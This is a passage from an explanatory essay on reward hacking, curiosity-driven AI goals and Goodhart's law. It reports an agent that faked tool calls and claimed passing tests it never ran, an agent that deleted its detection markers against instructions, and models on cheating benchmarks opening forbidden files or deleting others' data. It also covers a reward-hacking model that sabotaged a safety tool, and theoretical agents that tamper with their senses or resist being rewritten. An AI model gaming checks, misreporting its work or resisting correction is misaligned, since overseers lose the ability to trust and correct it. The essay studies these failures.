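In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to fix a fault. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one case it reported six successful tests and concluded that it had solved the problem, although it had run nothing.

To detect invented tool calls, the agent's code attached markers to the record of every real one. Claude tended to copy the markers when it invented a call, so a marker in Claude's own text indicated a fake. An agent could earn up to 1 point on a task for avoiding fakes, and after that up to another point if Claude used tools in every call. The final score was the average over three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

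Over 150 steps, one line of agents improved the logging of tool calls and then tried repairs such as deleting invented calls from the text. The best agent in this line scored 1.67, and the researchers judged that it had partly fixed the fault. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Without the markers, the check could not detect invented tool calls, so Claude could go on making them.

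A designer who kept only the highest-scoring agent would have discarded the partial repair and chosen the agent that disabled the check. Zhang and colleagues could trace what happened because the archive recorded every change to the code.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents because they found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see them. This fits METR's suggestion about RE-Bench. Hiding the functions wasn't enough, because they depended on markers in code the agent could edit. The main benchmark scores were better protected against this trick because they depended on whether the agent solved external programming problems, not on its own logs.

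### CheatBench and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Two newer tests measure how often current models cheat. Both cover tasks in general, and neither gives a rate for agents that optimise a training score.

The first is CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), it has ten categories of task in areas such as mathematics, research and programming. Each scenario contains a planted shortcut to a ready-made answer, which the instructions don't explicitly forbid. A model counts as cheating if it deliberately uses information it should have recognised as contrary to the purpose of the task.

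In September 2026, the cheating rates ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. They also varied by task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks but in every scenario involving knowledge work, such as writing reports. In one research task, a Claude Opus model had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, then opened the file. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview published by MIRI, Rogero (2026) notes that models may cheat more severely when stuck, but finds mixed evidence on how cheating relates to capability.

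In the later figures in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 was lowest at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Grok was at 78%. The two sets of results evidently cover different models, which may be why the minimum is lower, but IT Brew doesn't explain the change.

The second test is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's press release (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" in its usual sense. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says the term covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large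 file that another team was still using.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Models from the same company can differ a great deal. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

Opus 5.5 has a rate of 11% on CheatBench and 4.1% on the tracker, but the two rates do not measure the same tendency to cheat. The tests' designs may explain the gap. CheatBench plants a ready answer in every scenario, so its rate measures how often a model takes an available shortcut. A model that takes half the shortcuts it encounters would score 50% on such a test, but only 5% on a set of tasks where one in ten has a shortcut. The tracker describes its tasks as ordinary, and they may offer fewer or less tempting shortcuts. It also counts different things,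 including damage unrelated to finding an answer.

Neither rate directly measures the risk in automated research, because an agent that runs thousands of experiments and keeps the best results may select a rare hack for its high score. If 0.8% of attempts were hacks, 1,000 independent attempts would include about eight, and a search for the highest score would tend to select them.

Instructions may work better on recent models than they did on o3. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructing a model to do its own work can sometimes keep cheating under control, because developers have trained recent models to follow instructions very closely. He expects smarter models to find ways around badly worded rules. He also worries that training may teach models to evade monitors, a danger METR also saw in penalising detected hacks.

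### What hackable training can teach

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that learning to cheat can affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers took a pretrained model, hinted at ways it could cheat for reward, and trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to deceive users about its goals and cooperate with imagined bad actors. When asked to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Because the model was given hints, the experiment provides little evidence about how readily a model would discover the hacks unaided.

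Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks. A developer who tested it only by talking to it could have missed the problem.

Anthropic had more success changing the instructions used during training. When the instructions allowed reward hacking, other misbehaviour fell sharply, whereas strict warnings against hacking made it worse. The researchers think a model is less likely to associate hacking with deception or sabotage if hacking is permitted. This may limit the wider harm, but the score is still flawed because a model can earn reward without doing the task.

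## Knowledge or interest as an AI's only goal

An agent that edits its own score can easily gain reward without learning. Theorists have also studied agents whose only goal is to learn how their world works, using a much more robust measure of learning. Elon Musk has proposed a similar goal as a safety plan, arguing that a sufficiently curious AI would want to preserve humanity. His critics reply that an AI could learn a great deal and still be terrible for people.

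### Agents that maximise knowledge

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes an agent whose goal is to explore its world completely, without a teacher or outside reward. The agent starts with a list of all the environments it might be in. Each is a computer program that takes actions and returns observations, and shorter programs usually get a higher prior probability. The agent rules out every program that is inconsistent with its observations, and it plans its actions to rule out programs with as much total probability as it can.

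Suppose eight programs are equally likely and an observation rules out six of them. The agent gave that observation a probability of 1/4, so its surprise is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The agent has also gained 2 bits of knowledge about which program is running. As long as every candidate program is deterministic, surprise and knowledge gained are equal, and an agent can pursue one by maximising the other.

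This stops being true when the environment is partly random. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls the surprise-maximising version the entropy-seeking agent, and notes that noise distracts it from working out which environment it is in. Curious agents have the same weakness when faced with a noisy television.

In 2013 Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with expected information gain. This is the average amount by which the next observation will shift the agent's beliefs about its environment. If w(ν) is the probability the agent now gives to environment ν, and w(ν | o) the probability it will give after observing o, the expected gain from an action is

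Σₒ P(o) Σᵥ w(ν | o) log₂ [ w(ν | o) / w(ν) ]

where P(o) is the agent's probability of observing o. There is an easier way to get the same number. Take the agent's uncertainty about the next observation, and subtract the uncertainty that would remain on average if it knew which environment it was in.

Here is what each agent would earn, in bits, from the next toss of three coins:

| What the agent knows about the coin | Entropy-seeking agent | Information-seeking agent |
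|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 1.00 | 0 |
| It lands heads nine times in ten | 0.47 | 0 |
| It is one of these two, with equal probability | 0.88 | 0.15 |

When the agent already knows the coin's bias, no result can change its beliefs, so w(ν | o) equals w(ν), the logarithm is zero, and the agent earns nothing from the toss. For the third coin, the agent expects heads with a probability of 0.7, so its uncertainty about the toss is 0.88 bits. If it knew which coin it had, its uncertainty would average (1 + 0.47)/2 = 0.73 bits. It therefore expects to learn the difference, 0.15 bits. The entropy-seeking agent chooses the fair coin, although it has nothing left to learn about it. The information-seeking agent chooses the unidentified coin, from which it can expect to earn at most 1 bit in total, because it began with 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it had.

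The 2013 agent, unlike the one watching Belikov's die, counts only information about the rules that produce the results. Orseau and colleagues also show that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids traps it could never escape. It would gain far less from Yudkowsky's encrypting device, because a 256-bit key is worth at most 256 bits to it, however long the encrypted message is.

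### The delusion box

A capable agent might tamper with its own senses. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this using a "delusion box", an imagined device between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace any real observation with one of the agent's choosing. Ring and Orseau consider what four kinds of agent would do with the box.

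A reinforcement learner reads its reward from its observations, so it will have the box display the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box earns at least P per step, and leaving it alone earns at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent will therefore start using the box when P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

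The second agent has a goal defined by what it observes, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If it needs ten steps to actually reach the goal and three to fake the right observations, then by Ring and Orseau's formula it will use the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or about 0.8%. The third agent earns reward for correct predictions. It has the box show an easily predicted sequence forever, and so stops observing the world.

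The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box. It wrote the box's program, so it can predict the output exactly, and an observation it can predict rules nothing out. At most it learns that its world contains such a box, and it could learn much more from the rest of the world. In the MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that knowledge, unlike reward, can't be faked by manipulating what the agent sees.

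Ring and Orseau claim only that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently, so it might well try it. They offer arguments, not theorems. Their argument covers an ideal knowledge-seeker that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to act much the same. Their knowledge-seeker is also the older, entropy-seeking kind, which could ignore the box and spend its life watching static in a world with real randomness. The 2013 agent has no reason to use the box or watch static.

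An alternative is to keep the agent's goal but define it over the agent's model of the world, so that faked observations of success no longer count. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach but concedes that it needs an accurate model, since an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself.

### What the theory assumes

The argument about the delusion box depends on the fact that all these agents have unlimited computing power. A real agent could program the box to print the digits of a constant it had never calculated, and the digits would surprise it even though it wrote the program. Whether this would be cheating depends on whether the agent's designers count such digits as knowledge. The same question arose with the encrypting device and compression progress.

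The theory also assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list. Otherwise, even the 2013 agent can earn reward from noise. Suppose it believes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head moves its beliefs one way and each tail moves them back by the same amount, so it never settles on either answer. Whenever both answers look equally likely, it expects to learn 0.03 bits from the next toss. An agent that considered every computable environment would have the fair coin on its list and avoid this problem, but no physical machine can consider them all.

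Under these assumptions, Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best kind of agent to build as a general AI. Their standard is whether the agent behaves as designed, and they do not consider whether people would want to live alongside it.

### Musk's case for a curious AI

Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023. According to Dezeen, the goal stated on its website was to understand the true nature of the universe. In an audio discussion on Twitter reported by NBC San Diego, Musk said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but he didn't think that was realistic. He preferred to build an AI that was "maximally curious" and truth-seeking.

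He called this probably the safest approach because, to a superintelligence, humanity would be "much more interesting than not humanity". He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together (Fortune, 2023). By this reasoning, an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want humanity to continue.

Musk also had reasons for not programming morality into an AI. Somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and he worried that an AI taught a moral code might easily flip to the opposite. The first reason is serious, but the second has little evidence behind it. If goals did flip, a curious AI's goal could flip too, and it could come to prefer moon rocks to people.

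Musk's public confidence has varied. In July 2025, he thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, and wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). He gave a fuller version of his argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a mind must be curious and must exist to understand the universe, so it will want intelligence to spread and last. He said it will also want to know where humanity is heading, so it will want humanity to go on. He did not expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and he presented all of this as probable, not certain.

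SpaceX acquired xAI that same month. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) describes xAI's model, Grok, as truth-seeking and gives the mission as enabling humanity to understand the universe. An AI could come to understand the universe without people, but it needs them to fulfil this mission, which gives it a reason to keep them.

### Interesting to study is not the same as well treated

The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He liked the spirit of the plan but thought it wouldn't work, and would be bad if it did. To explain why it would be bad, he noted that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this seldom turns out well for the flies.

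A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might find it more efficient to dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest, perhaps crudely. It might be most curious about something people hardly care about, such as how fingerprints form. It would also eventually get bored. Alexander notes that scientists who built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen later went back to other experiments.

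An agent that maximises expected information gain has no further reason to keep people around once it has learned the regularities in human behaviour, because whatever unpredictability remains is noise to it. Musk could answer that human culture will never stop producing new regularities. That may be so, but the agent would still compare what it could learn from people with what it could learn by using the same matter and energy for something else.

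Patel agreed with Musk that people are more interesting than rocks, but objected that they are not necessarily more interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that an AI should care about the scope of intelligence as well as its scale. He argued that eliminating humanity would free only enough resources for a tiny increase in the number of identical robots. The AI would also lose all the information that humanity carries and never see how humanity might develop.

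This is a better argument than the comparison with Mars, because it weighs what the AI would gain against what it would lose. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why the robots would have to be identical, since an AI that values variety could build varied ones. He also objects that Musk keeps comparing humanity with trivial alternatives, when an agent that maximises interest will compare it with everything it could make. Arbital had made the same objection about compression progress. Even if the AI found humanity more interesting than the alternatives, it might redesign people to be as interesting as possible, which they might not enjoy.

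The AI could also preserve the information in humanity without preserving humanity. It could keep detailed scans and a small sample of living people, and lose little of what Musk says it would value. His argument gives the AI a reason not to wipe people out before studying them, but much less reason to leave eight billion of them free and well fed.

Patel had pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk also replied that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. But people protect chimpanzees for many reasons besides curiosity, and they have also put chimpanzees in laboratories out of curiosity.

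The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* argues that giving an AI a more human kind of curiosity would be about as hard as giving it human values. People find some truths far more interesting than others, and usually prefer gossip about their friends to the number of electrons in a carbon atom. A designer would have to reconcile many people's preferences, turn them into a training objective and make sure the AI actually adopted it. Giving an AI good values in general requires the same steps, applied to preferences about outcomes rather than ideas. Even success might not help, since people seem to find conflict more interesting than harmony, at least in fiction. An AI with the same taste might preserve poverty and disease to see how people cope.

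Expected information gain avoids most of that work because its formula is fairly short, but the formula is short only because it counts all information equally, whatever the agent is learning about.

### Complexity as a moral value

Musk's remark about identical robots draws on an intuition that a forum user called Dmytry had tried to turn into a theory. In *Complexity based moral values*, he suggests that many ordinary moral judgements follow a rough sense of complexity. Happiness from art or friendship involves complicated stimuli and brain machinery, while happiness from a wire and a battery is simple, and people find it repellent. He meant this as an observation about people and said explicitly that it was not a design for an AI.

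The idea handles copies in an attractive way. If describing one person takes L bits, describing a million exact copies takes only about 20 bits more, to give their number. A million different people take far more, though less than a million times L because people have a lot in common. Value measured this way behaves like a sum for different things but hardly grows with identical ones, which fits many people's feeling that an exact duplicate adds little. Dmytry thought it could also explain why the torture of one person might outweigh a speck of dust in the eyes of any number of others.

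One commenter replied that people want others to be happy for specific reasons, which happen not to be simple, rather than for just any complex reason. His example of a complex reason was that the numbers of red and black cars on the way to work have a prime number as their greatest common divisor. Dmytry answered, correctly, that this calculation is very simple compared with appreciating a painting. Another commenter avoided this objection by asking whether Dmytry would take a pill that made his happiness depend on a function far more complex than his present tastes and completely unrelated to them. The question shows that complexity alone can't make happiness worth having.

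The measure also shares a problem that Aaronson and colleagues found in Kolmogorov complexity, which is that random noise scores as highly complex. Commenters pointed out that the theory, taken at face value, implies that we should heat people to the highest possible temperature or throw them into a black hole. Dmytry wanted random noise to count as simple and the works of Shakespeare to count as complex even when encrypted, although nobody without the key could tell encrypted Shakespeare from noise. Someone therefore has to say what the data is before his measure can be applied. A commenter suspected that it counted only the information Dmytry found interesting.

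The deepest objection, made by one commenter, is that people value complex things, but the complexity is a result of what they value and not the reason they value it. Similarly, a set of true beliefs will be consistent, but making beliefs consistent does not make them true. Another commenter distinguished between saying that human values are complex and saying that humans value complexity. Dmytry's observation still roughly describes many human judgements, but it does not justify maximising complexity, because the things people care about are a tiny part of all the complex things there could be.

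### Gaming the measure, or learning and doing harm

Some of the disasters in these arguments come from a faulty measure of learning, but others would happen even if the agent learned exactly as its designers intended.

| What the agent does | What it maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Watches static | Surprise | It learns nothing |
| Feeds itself an easy sequence | Correct predictions | It learns nothing |
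| Empties the solar system | Certainty about every atom | It removes what it was supposed to study |
| Replaces people with heat | Complexity | It destroys all the structure that mattered |
| Dissects people, or keeps a control group in misery | Information gain | It learns, and people suffer |
| Moves on once it understands people | Information gain | It learns, and people lose their protection |

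The third row comes from Alexander, who used it to argue that designers couldn't install true curiosity even if they wanted to. Training rewards an AI for curious-looking behaviour, such as finding lost cities and sending probes to Neptune, and many different goals would produce that behaviour. One such goal is to be certain where everything is, which is easiest when nothing is left. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Musk's wish to know where humanity will go is easiest to satisfy if humanity goes nowhere.

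Expected information gain would rule out both of these as a goal, because an AI can learn little from an empty and predictable world. It would also rule out Alexander's example of an AI that replaces people with random noise. But his argument is about what an AI picks up in training, so a good formula answers only part of it. The designer would still need to get the AI to adopt that formula as its goal.

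Musk proposes to deal with cheating by testing an AI against reality, since nobody can fool physics. A rocket with a design error, for example, blows up. This would catch an AI that fooled itself about its discoveries, but Patel objected that an AI could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it had done. Patel also mentioned physicists who made real discoveries for the Soviet and Nazi governments. Their work was truth-seeking in Musk's sense but did nothing to make those governments better. Better tests of learning address the first four rows of the table but not the last two.

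An agent that games its measure isn't necessarily harmless, even if it only uses a delusion box. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite an agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box already has the maximum reward, so it only has to protect its code, and in their simplified case it behaves exactly like an agent built to survive. They suggest that an agent with a fixed goal might first look for a safe place to use the box, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

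The knowledge-seeker has a similar motive, since it can't keep learning if someone rewrites it. Alexander advised first building an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be maximally curious, and tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people. If he instead began with an AI that cared only about learning, it would have a reason to stop him from changing it.

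## When the measure and the goal come apart

The seven cases so far fail in different ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a better measure of learning would stop an agent from watching static, but not a curious AI from dissecting people. Several researchers have tried to work out in general when maximising a proxy harms the goal. They weren't thinking specifically about rewards for learning, but their results explain a good deal about these cases.

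### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus a random error, the top-scoring options tend to have errors in their favour as well as real merit, so they turn out worse than expected from their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. The team will probably be better than a random one, but not as good as you would expect from its height. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this.

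Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which people observed its link to the goal. For example, wind speed changes with height differently near the ground than it does higher up, so a rule learned at low altitude eventually fails.

In causal failure, the agent changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain, and altering students' grades doesn't improve their education.

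Adversarial failure involves a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. On a strict reading, the category then covers every agent that a designer trains with a reward, which is too broad to be useful here. The table therefore uses "adversarial" only where one system works against another system's measurement.

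| Case | Kind of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy television | Regressional, and causal if the agent has the remote control | High error is partly noise, and changing the channel adds error without adding anything to learn |
| Encrypting device | Extremal and causal | Compression usually goes with understanding, but not for data that the agent had made to order |
| Forgetting cycle | Causal | The agent lowers its own starting point |
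| Repeated queries to an audit | Regressional and adversarial | The attacker searches for lucky scores on purpose |
| Convoluted theorems | Extremal | Ordinary theorems are seldom hard because of a long string of alternatives |
| Novelty and complexity | Extremal, and adversarial when a generator misleads a judge | Unusual behaviour stops being interesting, or the judge meets text unlike any it knows |
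| Research agents' scores | Regressional for lucky versions, causal and adversarial for tampering | The search keeps lucky results, or the agent changes the scoring |
| Curious AI | Extremal | Curiosity has often served people, but an AI could learn more by harming them |

Different kinds of mismatch between the measure and the goal need different remedies. A designer can correct for luck by retesting the winner on new problems, but retesting won't help if the agent controls the test.

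The kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart from results alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned judge of quality, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so the judge learns to favour length, and training then produces long answers that are no better. This failure is causal, but in the study's data it would look much like the regressional kind. Adversarial failures were not expected in the study because its models were too weak for adversarial strategies. By 2025, however, the model o3 was replacing scoring routines.

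According to *Embedded Agency*, the four kinds tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. This is a good reason to keep checking for new failures after fixing those that show up in weak agents.

### How often the goal suffers

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues counted how often optimising a proxy eventually harms the goal. They used small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, where they could calculate the true reward. For each environment they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by mixing in more and more of the other.

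They scaled the rewards so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and optimised each proxy under increasing pressure. They then measured

drop = (highest true reward at any pressure) − (true reward at full pressure)

If the true reward climbs to 0.8 and then falls to 0.5, the drop is 0.3.

Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure counts any drop, however small, and depends on how the researchers mixed their random rewards, so it doesn't mean that one in five real proxies will fail. A proxy can also be poor without causing a drop, if the true reward rises a little and then levels off.

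They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. Each reward function can be drawn as an arrow through this solid, pointing in the direction in which the reward rises fastest. The angle between the arrows for the proxy and the true reward shows how far the two disagree.

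Training on the proxy moves the policy along the proxy's arrow. While the policy is inside the solid, this also raises the true reward, as long as the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a side, it can't go straight on, so it slides along the side in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Moving in that direction may lower the true reward.

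Suppose the arrows have length 1 and are 60° apart, and a side turns the policy 45° off the proxy's arrow, away from the true reward's. Each unit of movement then raises the proxy by cos 45° = 0.71 and changes the true reward by cos 105° = −0.26. If the arrows were only 30° apart, the true reward would still rise, by cos 75° = 0.26. With a more accurate proxy, the policy can therefore turn more sharply before the true reward starts to fall. As training goes on, the path turns further from the proxy's arrow, so the proxy's gains shrink and the true reward becomes more likely to drop under stronger optimisation.

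This leads to a rule for stopping early. If the designer knows that the arrows are at most θ apart, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below

sin θ

In the 60° example, sin θ is 0.87, more than the gain of 0.71, so training stops at the side. At 30°, sin θ is 0.5 and training continues. The rule gives the right result in both cases.

The rule eliminated every drop in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It gives up this much because it guards against the worst case. In the 60° example, the true reward's arrow could also lie on the other side of the proxy's arrow, and then sliding along the side would raise the true reward by cos 15° = 0.97 per unit. The designer doesn't know which side the arrow is on, so the rule forgoes that gain. The designer also has to know θ, and underestimating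 it removes the guarantee.

This theory assumes that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward, so it doesn't fit rewards for learning well. A reward for surprise, for example, shrinks as the world model improves. For a language model that trains on its own problems, it is simpler to stop training when held-out scores start to fall, as they did in R-Zero's fourth round.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

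Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can use any policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Designers therefore have few options for a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation.

This is because an agent can randomise. If a proxy is unhackable, some policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. The agent can toss a biased coin at the start to choose between these two, and can get any average value in between by changing the bias. Suppose a third policy is worth as much as a 60% chance of the best policy and a 40% chance of the worst by the true reward, but only as much as a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst by the proxy. If the agent switched from this policy to a fair coin toss between the best and the worst, the proxy would rise and the true reward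 would fall, so the proxy would be hackable. To rule out every such switch, each policy must be worth the same chance of the best policy by both measures.

Limiting the agent to policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because the same problem comes up among those policies. But if the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, and at least two of them behave differently, then every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor an exact copy of the true ranking. Sometimes, but not always, this proxy can be a simpler version of the true reward. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, but rewards the robot equally for each room. This is safe because any two rooms together are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, it is no longer safe, because the robot gets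 more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which together are worth 2.5, than for cleaning only the kitchen.

A particular proxy can rank options in the wrong order even when the list of options is finite. If an agent can choose only between a coin and a new pattern, a reward for prediction error still makes it choose the coin. But a proposer that can write any theorem or program has far more options, too many for its designer to check for such reversals.

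Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict what the agent can do or limit how hard it optimises.

### Why rare, large errors matter

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome depends heavily on how often the proxy is badly wrong. They write the proxy as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They then ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M.

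Suppose a proxy score is the sum of a goal value and an independent error, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the two have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score. An option with a score of m therefore has an expected goal value of only m/2, but a higher score always means a higher expected goal value.

Now suppose the error has the density

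(2/π) / (1 + x²)²

It still has mean 0 and variance 1, so the overall correlation between proxy and goal is about 0.71 in both cases. But this density falls roughly as 1/x⁴, which is called a power-law tail, so very large errors are much more common than under the normal distribution. The expected goal values, calculated numerically for the second error, are as follows:

| Proxy score | Expected goal value with normal error | Expected goal value with power-law error |
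|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With the power-law error, the expected goal value rises with the score at first, then falls back towards its average of 0. At 10, the goal's density is about 2 × 10⁻²² of its peak, while the error's density is about one ten-thousandth of its peak. A score of 10 is therefore almost certainly due to a large error. For a high score m, the expected goal value is roughly 4/m.

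The designer might not notice this in a small trial. The best of about 50 options typically scores around 3, where the expected goal value is close to its peak. Only about one option in 4,500 scores 10 or more, so an agent has to search thousands of options before it chooses ones that are barely better than average on the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for a goal that lies between 0 and 1 and an error with a power-law tail. If both the goal and the error have power-law tails, the one with the thicker tail tends to dominate. Their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that if proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99, it may be harmful to be more selective than the top 14%. A designer would need a correlation of about 0.99995 to pick the top 1% safely.

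In these examples the error is independent of the goal, so extreme optimisation only loses what moderate optimisation had gained. If the largest errors occur where the goal value is low, the result can be much worse than no optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal value falls without limit. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi describe another in which it falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, so a thinner tail is not always safer. They also show that if the goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal value keeps rising even when the two are correlated.

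Tampering resembles the dangerous case. When o3 interfered with a timer, its program seemed almost infinitely fast, and no legitimate improvement could have scored as high. The largest errors came from runs in which the agent had avoided the real work. This may also be why METR found it useful to check suspiciously high scores for cheating.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a system and its surroundings makes large errors more common. In a toy simulation, a designer chose among versions of a recommendation system using a measure that underestimated how addicted the user would become. Across 100,000 versions, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the goal. The best version had a goal value of 56,539, but the version that scored highest on the measure had a goal value of 986. They admit that this simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems. The tails of real rewards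 for learning are largely unknown, so no one can yet use the theory to predict when a particular reward will fail.

*Embedded Agency* describes quantilization, a way for an agent to avoid seeking extreme scores. The designer chooses a trusted source of options, and the agent picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of them. If the average error over the trusted source is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With an average error of 0.02, picking from the top 10% limits the expected overestimate to 0.2, but picking from the top 1% raises the limit to 2. It is hard to find a source to trust and to choose f. Wei and colleagues advise keeping a proposer close to its original instructions, which is a similar idea but lacks the guarantee.

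### Five conditions

The cases suggest five conditions that make it more likely that a measure of learning will part from the learning its designers want:

- The agent influences the data it is scored on. It can then turn on a television, order encrypted data or write convoluted theorems. On a fixed test it has to improve, unless it can get at the test itself.
- Gains count but losses do not. An agent can forget a skill and earn reward for learning it again. When losses count in full on a fixed test, the rewards add up to the real improvement.
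- The supply of cheap progress is unlimited. A device can keep issuing new keys, and a proposer can always add another "or".
- The measure ignores what the learning is for. A seed can earn as much as a law of physics, or more. In the theorem-proving experiment, showing the proposer an unsolved target helped much more than adding a judge.
- The optimiser is strong and runs for a long time. The proposer in Lean began to produce far more of its convoluted statements after about 4 million attempted proofs. A weak compressor can't profit from a seed at all.

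The first four conditions create opportunities for the agent to earn reward without useful learning, and the fifth determines whether it finds them. The table compares the cases on the first four:

| Case | Agent influences its data | Losses go uncounted | Cheap progress is unlimited | Purpose is ignored | What researchers tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy television | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rewarding progress, which works well against unrelated noise |
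| Encrypting device | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Weighting the data or using a sealed audit, neither tested on such a device |
| Forgetting cycle | No | Yes | Yes | No | Signed progress on a sealed audit, which limits the total reward |
| Difficult tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Showing a target, which helped a lot, and a judge, which helped a little |
| Novelty and complexity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A language model as judge, which helped when nothing was optimised against it |
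| Research agents' scores | Often | Partly | Sometimes | Partly | Retesting on other problems, where about 60% of one gain remained |
| Ideal knowledge-seeker | Yes | No | No | Yes | No tested remedy for harm to people |

(Losses go uncounted for difficult tasks because a task the solver has forgotten can become suitably difficult again. For research agents, the entry is "partly" because a search keeps its best versions and ignores the rest.)

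The forgetting cycle shows that an agent can earn false progress without influencing its data. The ideal knowledge-seeker's reward, by contrast, is very hard to fake, but it doesn't reflect whether people want the knowledge or how the agent gets it.

### When a proxy keeps helping

Proxies can work better in practice than the theory suggests. In the experiment by Karwowski and colleagues, more than 80% of cases showed no drop. Absolute Zero's solver improved by about 10 points on benchmarks that its proposer's reward didn't measure. Designers often have to choose between an imperfect proxy and almost no training signal, and in that case the proxy may well be the better choice.

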